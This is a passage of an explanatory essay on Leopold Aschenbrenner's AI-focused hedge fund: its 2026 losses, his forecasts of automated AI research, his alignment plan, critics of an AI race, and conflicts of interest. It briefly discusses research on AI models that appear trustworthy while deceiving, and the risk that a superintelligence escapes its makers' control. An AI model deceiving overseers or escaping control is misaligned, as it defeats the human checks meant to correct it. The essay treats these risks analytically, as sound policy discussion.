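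The step from today's speed-up to 95% automation is the weakest. Aschenbrenner concedes that the curve behind it is a hypothesis he did not fit to data. He also concedes that researchers with AI help can write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips and some of the work needs human judgment. He thinks this will slow the acceleration but not stop it. But if experiments limit the pace of discovery, even fully automating the coding might add little. Huxiu adds that much of the data comes from the companies' own reports.

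He extends the forecast to revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, and he expects Anthropic and OpenAI together to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Professional investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic alone. One way he sees to reach $1 trillion is for 50,000 people to each use about $20 million of Claude a year. In mid-November, his own firm was spending at a rate of about $18 million a year, or about $600,000 for each of its roughly 30 employees. The other way is for AI to take a few percent of the roughly $30 trillion the world pays in white-collar wages.

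He thinks that if he is right, more than 400 S&P 500 companies will be worth little, because AI will be able to copy the expertise that makes them profitable. He includes Nvidia, whose chips the industry now depends on. He expects only a few things, such as the *Mona Lisa*, to hold their value permanently. The fund therefore prefers assets that can repay their cost before AI makes them obsolete, such as memory and computing capacity.

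In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would do an AI researcher's work by 2027, with superintelligence perhaps a year or so later. The letter gives much the same dates, so by his own account progress has not run ahead of schedule. In a passage that Varun quotes from the New Yorker profile *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (2026), Stephen Witt credits the essay with correctly predicting the scale of spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for software firms and AI that outperforms people with PhDs. Aschenbrenner also wrote that AI would need to earn about $100 billion a year to keep the spending going, and Anthropic alone is now close to that. His claims about a fully automated researcher and superintelligence are still untested. He told Witt that 2027 would be the last year in which modern life "still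 feels a little normal".

### Position size and the forecast

Most critics of the fund do not dispute its forecast about AI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuing companies, wrote in August that the problem was how conviction had affected the management of positions, not the bet on AI, according to Huxiu. Jerry Diao, who coaches people for Wall Street jobs, told Son that Aschenbrenner might eventually prove right about AI, but that anyone who trades public shares must be ready for sudden swings. Elon Musk joked on X that the fund should rename itself for its lack of situational awareness. A few hours later he added that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that timing mattered enormously, ifeng reports.

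Aschenbrenner largely agrees. In 2024 he had said that his first and second task was not to blow up. In remarks Varun quotes, he now says that "we had an arrogant West Coast attitude" towards East Coast investors and that the market humbled the firm.

The critics are right that the July losses are weak evidence about the forecast. Investors sold because of spending and borrowing costs, not because they had learned that AI was improving more slowly than they thought. The fund's losses depended on how much it had borrowed and on whether Micron fell as far as SK Hynix. An investor with the same views and no loans would have taken painful losses in July but kept the shares for the rebound.

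The same reasoning applies to the 439% gain of the first half. The fund made money because other investors came to want memory chips, electricity and data centers, and borrowing multiplied the profit. Its holdings rose and fell together, so its record is closer to one large successful bet than to dozens of separate ones. That record is good evidence that the market underestimated demand for computing in 2024, but weak evidence about 2028, because demand could grow just as fast if AI stayed very useful and never automated its own development. June 2027 will be a more direct test, since by his schedule Claude should then be doing half of Anthropic's research and development unaided.

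## Does the fund show a changed view of AI safety?

Aschenbrenner left a team that was trying to make superintelligent AI controllable, and within months he had started a firm that profits when companies spend more on AI than investors expect. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner either no longer thinks the existential risk from AI is a big deal or is arguably being disingenuous. His writing suggests that he may instead think the danger is real, that researchers can solve the problem, and that somebody will build superintelligence whatever he does.

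### What he has said about alignment

In early 2023, before the Superalignment team existed, Aschenbrenner published a post called *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on making AI more capable. He thought most alignment research was not on track to solve the problem. But he called the problem solvable, and wanted many more of the best machine learning researchers to work on it in a large, well-funded effort.

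In the 2024 essay he still called alignment unsolved and warned that failure during a rapid jump to superintelligence could be catastrophic. Under his plan, researchers would first align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, using methods such as weak-to-strong training, AI assistants that help people find errors, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Once they could trust those systems, they would have millions of copies work on aligning the next generation. Isolated computers, close monitoring and limits on what models learned would provide a second defense if alignment failed. He called this "muddling through" and "in some sense a terrible plan", but said it might be the only one available.

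Aschenbrenner already believed in 2023 that the alignment problem was solvable. By 2024 he expected automated researchers to do most of the work on it, and he wrote far more about Chinese espionage and competition between governments.

Shortly after the essay came out, jeffreycaruso (2024), in *jeffreycaruso's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, asked what had happened to Aschenbrenner's concerns over safety. Another user, mesaoptimizer, drew on the Patel interview to answer that Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a sudden leap in general intelligence that would make existing alignment methods useless. In this account, he sees alignment as a practical engineering problem, perhaps somewhat harder than making models capable, and thinks that progress on one often helps the other. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. mesaoptimizer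 concluded that Aschenbrenner "isn't concerned about safety", which goes too far, since he had just written that failure could be catastrophic. The rest of the account explains how he could found an AI fund without changing his mind about safety.

His 2026 statements are harder to compare, because press accounts of the November letter focus on forecasts, holdings and losses. In the line that Dina quotes, "existential risk" means the risk that the fund fails. If he still holds to his 2024 plan of having automated researchers align superintelligence, the dates in the letter would give them only about a year to do it.

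He did discuss a danger from AI with Stephen Witt of the New Yorker. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, reports that Aschenbrenner expects groups of hundreds of AI agents to do most white-collar work soon, giving enormous power to the few people directing them. He admires Edmund Burke, who predicted nine years before Napoleon took power that the French Revolution would end under a military strongman, and he fears that AI could have similar results. This worry is about who will control AI rather than whether anyone will be able to, which is the question alignment research addresses. He had already raised it in the essay, where he feared both dictators and unaccountable company heads controlling superintelligence.

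Aschenbrenner's work has changed more than his stated views. In 2023 he counted far too few alignment researchers, and he no longer does alignment research himself. He told Patel that the firm would be partly a think tank. Goldman's profile, for which he declined to comment, describes private talks with technology executives, investors and policymakers but mentions no safety research or grants from the fund. He or the fund may have made grants privately, since stock filings would not show them.

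### The case for continuity

Aschenbrenner argued in the essay that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that China would try hard to build it or steal it. He thought a close race was the most dangerous situation, because either side could fall behind if it paused when its systems behaved strangely. A lead of a year or two, unlike one of two months, would let a country spend some of that time on safety. He therefore wanted the United States and its allies to build the data centers on their own soil, protect their models from theft, and eventually put the work under government control. From that position they could offer China a deal.

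Someone who believes this could buy shares in American power and data center companies and still care about safety. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, told Goldman that the fund was a "theory of change". By putting money behind his forecast, Aschenbrenner gained credibility with investors. The bet is good evidence that he believes the forecast, but someone indifferent to safety could have made the same bet.

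Over the past two years, companies have moved quickly on one part of his plan, building data centers. But Dubach, reviewing the essay in May 2026, found that commercial deals and looser export controls had diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The fund profits from the construction whether or not the security and government control follow. An investor who agreed with the whole essay would have reason to worry about this, even while making money.

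Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behavior in AI models has weakened the essay's case for optimism about safety. The objection is serious because the essay's plan depends on trusting one generation of AI to align the next. If a model can appear trustworthy when it isn't, its work on its successor may be unreliable in ways that people can't detect.

### Critics of the race

Critics from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that has long warned about superintelligence, agreed with much of the essay. They too thought superintelligence might be only 5 to 15 years away and that AI companies were careless about security. But they thought nobody was close to knowing how to control a superintelligence, so whichever country built one first would probably lose control of it, and everyone would die.

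These critics wanted the United States to lead an alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people. As a first step, governments could restrict advanced development to a few monitored data centers, under the same rules for every country that signed. They argued that a ban would be easier than Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires scientists to solve problems they don't yet understand, within a few years, in a field where progress has been slow. His plan also requires a large government program to make almost no serious mistakes. A ban requires governments to stop companies from doing something, which governments often do.

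In the essay, Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and written, "This seems fanciful to me." He argued that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so each side would have a strong reason to break the agreement and to suspect the other of breaking it. He also noted that countries had struggled to keep even climate agreements, which he considered far easier.

That reply assumes that the winner could control what it built. If both governments believed that superintelligence would destroy its makers, neither would have a reason to cheat. But better chips and algorithms would make a ban easier to break every year, and one lapse could be enough to defeat it. The case for a ban therefore depends largely on how likely catastrophe is without one. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may reasonably fear losing to China more, while someone who puts it at 90% will see little point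 in winning. People on both sides rely heavily on judgments they held before the argument began.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objected on different grounds, arguing that desperate measures to win a race by 2027 are unnecessary if AGI is further off, since another decade would allow progress on both alignment and trust between governments. It cited a survey in which researchers gave even odds that AI research would be automated by 2060. That date now looks much too late, given how much of the leading companies' research AI already does. The shorter schedule makes Aschenbrenner's urgency more reasonable, but it also leaves less time for the alignment work his plan requires.

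Others worried more about the essay's effects than about whether he was right about China. A former strategist in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work, told Goldman that talk of a "race to AGI" becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Aschenbrenner had belonged to the movement and cofounded its chapter at Columbia. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, admired the essay but feared that officials who wanted to speed up AI at any cost would use it, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Agreeing with them would contradict the essay, in which he wanted a lead to allow time for caution. But his plan to slow down after taking the lead is harder for officials to adopt than a slogan about beating China.

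### What the fund gives him a reason to want

The fund also worried people who did not doubt his sincerity. Its investments gain when AI advances faster than the market expects, so Aschenbrenner and his investors have a financial interest in faster progress, even when slower progress would be safer. He also advises people who make decisions about AI and would lose a great deal of money if they followed the opposite advice, so critics can object to the conflict of interest without showing that he lies.

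The July crash, which began with worries about spending and borrowing costs, gives an idea of how much the fund could lose. A government order to stop building large data centers would presumably hit the fund's companies much harder, though the fund now has no bank loans to make the damage worse. Aschenbrenner's investors might also object. Critics in 2024 noted that backers such as Patrick Collison seemed more interested in economic and technological progress than in risks from AI.

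*Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* (Pucker, 2026), a profile in the Austrian magazine *trend*, reports a related accusation from the safety community, that Aschenbrenner stokes geopolitical fears and then profits from them. The timing is evidence against the cruder version, that he raised these fears only to make money, because he pressed OpenAI's management about foreign theft in 2023, before he had a fund. But he announced the fund in the same month as the essay, and its early investors were the kind of people likely to read the essay.

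His refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement, which cost him his equity, is the best evidence that money doesn't determine what he says. Even the critics who were nervous about the fund gave him credit for it. They also conceded that a fund could teach him a great deal about the industry, that safety research needed more donors, and that he might be right about keeping an American lead. But he gave up that equity once, when he was 22 and had a career ahead of him. His stake in the fund is much larger, and a spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that almost all of his net worth was invested in it.

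The Anthropic stake adds a more specific conflict of interest. Varun notes that Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Aschenbrenner had wanted independence from the laboratories, but he now has financial and family ties to one of the most important. Those ties are relevant when he discusses Anthropic's models or how governments should regulate the company.

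### Whether the investments speed up AI

The fund can have an incentive to want faster AI progress without causing it. When it buys existing shares on a stock exchange, its money goes to the previous owner, not the company. The company also receives nothing when the fund trades put and call options, which are contracts with other investors.

The company can still benefit indirectly if the purchase raises its share price. To raise $1 billion for a data center, for example, it must issue 20 million new shares at $50 each but fewer than 17 million at $60, so the existing owners give up less of the company. Economists call this a lower cost of capital, and it makes some additional projects worthwhile.

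This effect is tiny for most investors, but it may have been larger for this fund because so many people copied its trades. As with T1 Energy, news of the fund's holding raised Nebius's share price, adding several billion dollars to its market value, Pucker reports. Such a rise helps a company build only if it sells shares or borrows while the price is high. But the fund's forced selling in July presumably made it harder for the same companies to raise money, and its bets against Nvidia and other chipmakers would have had a slight effect in the same direction.

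When a fund buys new shares, however, the cash goes to the company. The same is true when it exercises warrants, which are company-issued rights to buy new shares. If a fund exercises warrants on 10 million shares at $20 each, the company receives $200 million.

| Investment | How the fund acquired it | Did the company get new money? |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Repeated purchases of listed shares in 2025 | Probably not |
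| SK Hynix | Bought from late 2024; also took part in its 2026 listing | Not from ordinary market purchases; from the listing only if it sold new shares |
| Anthropic | Funding round in February 2025 | Almost certainly |
| MatX and Fluidstack | Private investments | Probably |
| SharonAI | Not stated in the 13F | Yes, if it bought new shares or exercised warrants |

Anthropic is the clearest case. A funding round raises money for the company, and AI developers spend much of what they raise on computing. But the fund's stake originally cost an estimated $340 million, which would have paid for only around 1% of the kind of cluster that Aschenbrenner expected by 2026. Anthropic could probably have raised that money elsewhere. It received no more cash when the stake later rose in value.

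The investments in MatX and Fluidstack may matter more per dollar, because young companies have fewer other sources of money. SharonAI, the largest holding in the September filing, could be a larger example than either. If much of the money the fund spent on its shares went to SharonAI itself, that money paid quite directly for more computing capacity. But a 13F does not show whether a manager bought shares from the company or from other investors.

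The former strategist who spoke to Goldman argued that at the size of Aschenbrenner's fund, "you're meaningfully providing capital." That is fair for the private investments but too strong for most of the portfolio. His effect on how other people think about AI is probably larger. During the DeepSeek selloff of early 2025, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares when an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

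### Money for safety later

A defender could accept some acceleration and argue that the profits will do more good than harm. Effective altruists have long praised people who earn a lot in order to give it away. A donor who wants to reduce the risks of AI also needs the most money if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should have risen. Holding them for this reason is sometimes called mission hedging. Aschenbrenner's plan for alignment strengthens the argument because it relies on automated researchers, and a dollar spent on them in 2027 might buy far more work than a dollar spent on a salary in 2024.

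The fund could serve as a hedge against AI risk only if its money were available at the right moment and someone spent it on safety. The fund lost most of its value in July while AI kept advancing, so its value does not reliably follow that risk. Aschenbrenner had already seen money meant for good causes vanish at the FTX Future Fund. He told Patel that he founded the firm because capital would matter after AGI and because he wanted independence. Goldman's profile mentions no promise to give the profits to safety work, and most of the fund's money belongs to investors who can do as they like with it.

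### The argument after the losses

In August 2026 effective altruists argued about what the fund's near-collapse meant for their movement. One critic thought it absurd to put a 24-year-old with no experience in charge of a $50 billion hedge fund. The critic saw a repeat of the mistake made with Bankman-Fried, in which people impressed by a young person's intelligence assume that it carries over to a field where he has no experience. The critic did not accuse Aschenbrenner of bad faith, and acknowledged that much of the movement had been skeptical of his essay and plans. Others wanted the movement to recruit more older people with practical knowledge.

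Several people replied that nobody had put Aschenbrenner in charge of anything. He founded the fund himself, with a few hundred million dollars at most from investors outside the movement, and it became enormous mainly because its bets paid off. Carl Shulman, who had previously worked at a hedge fund, was with him from early on. The first investors were still well ahead after the crash, so it is odd to treat them as victims. The critic answered that even $100 million was too much to entrust to a beginner, and that the lenders in particular had shown poor judgment.

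The replies are right about who was responsible, since the movement did not own or run the fund, and the Collisons and the banks could judge the risk for themselves. But the warning about talent applies to Aschenbrenner's other role, as an adviser on AI policy. He was early and largely right about the demand for computing, then badly wrong about how his own hedges would behave. Neither his gains nor his losses are evidence for his claims that researchers can align superintelligence in time and that a treaty with China would fail.
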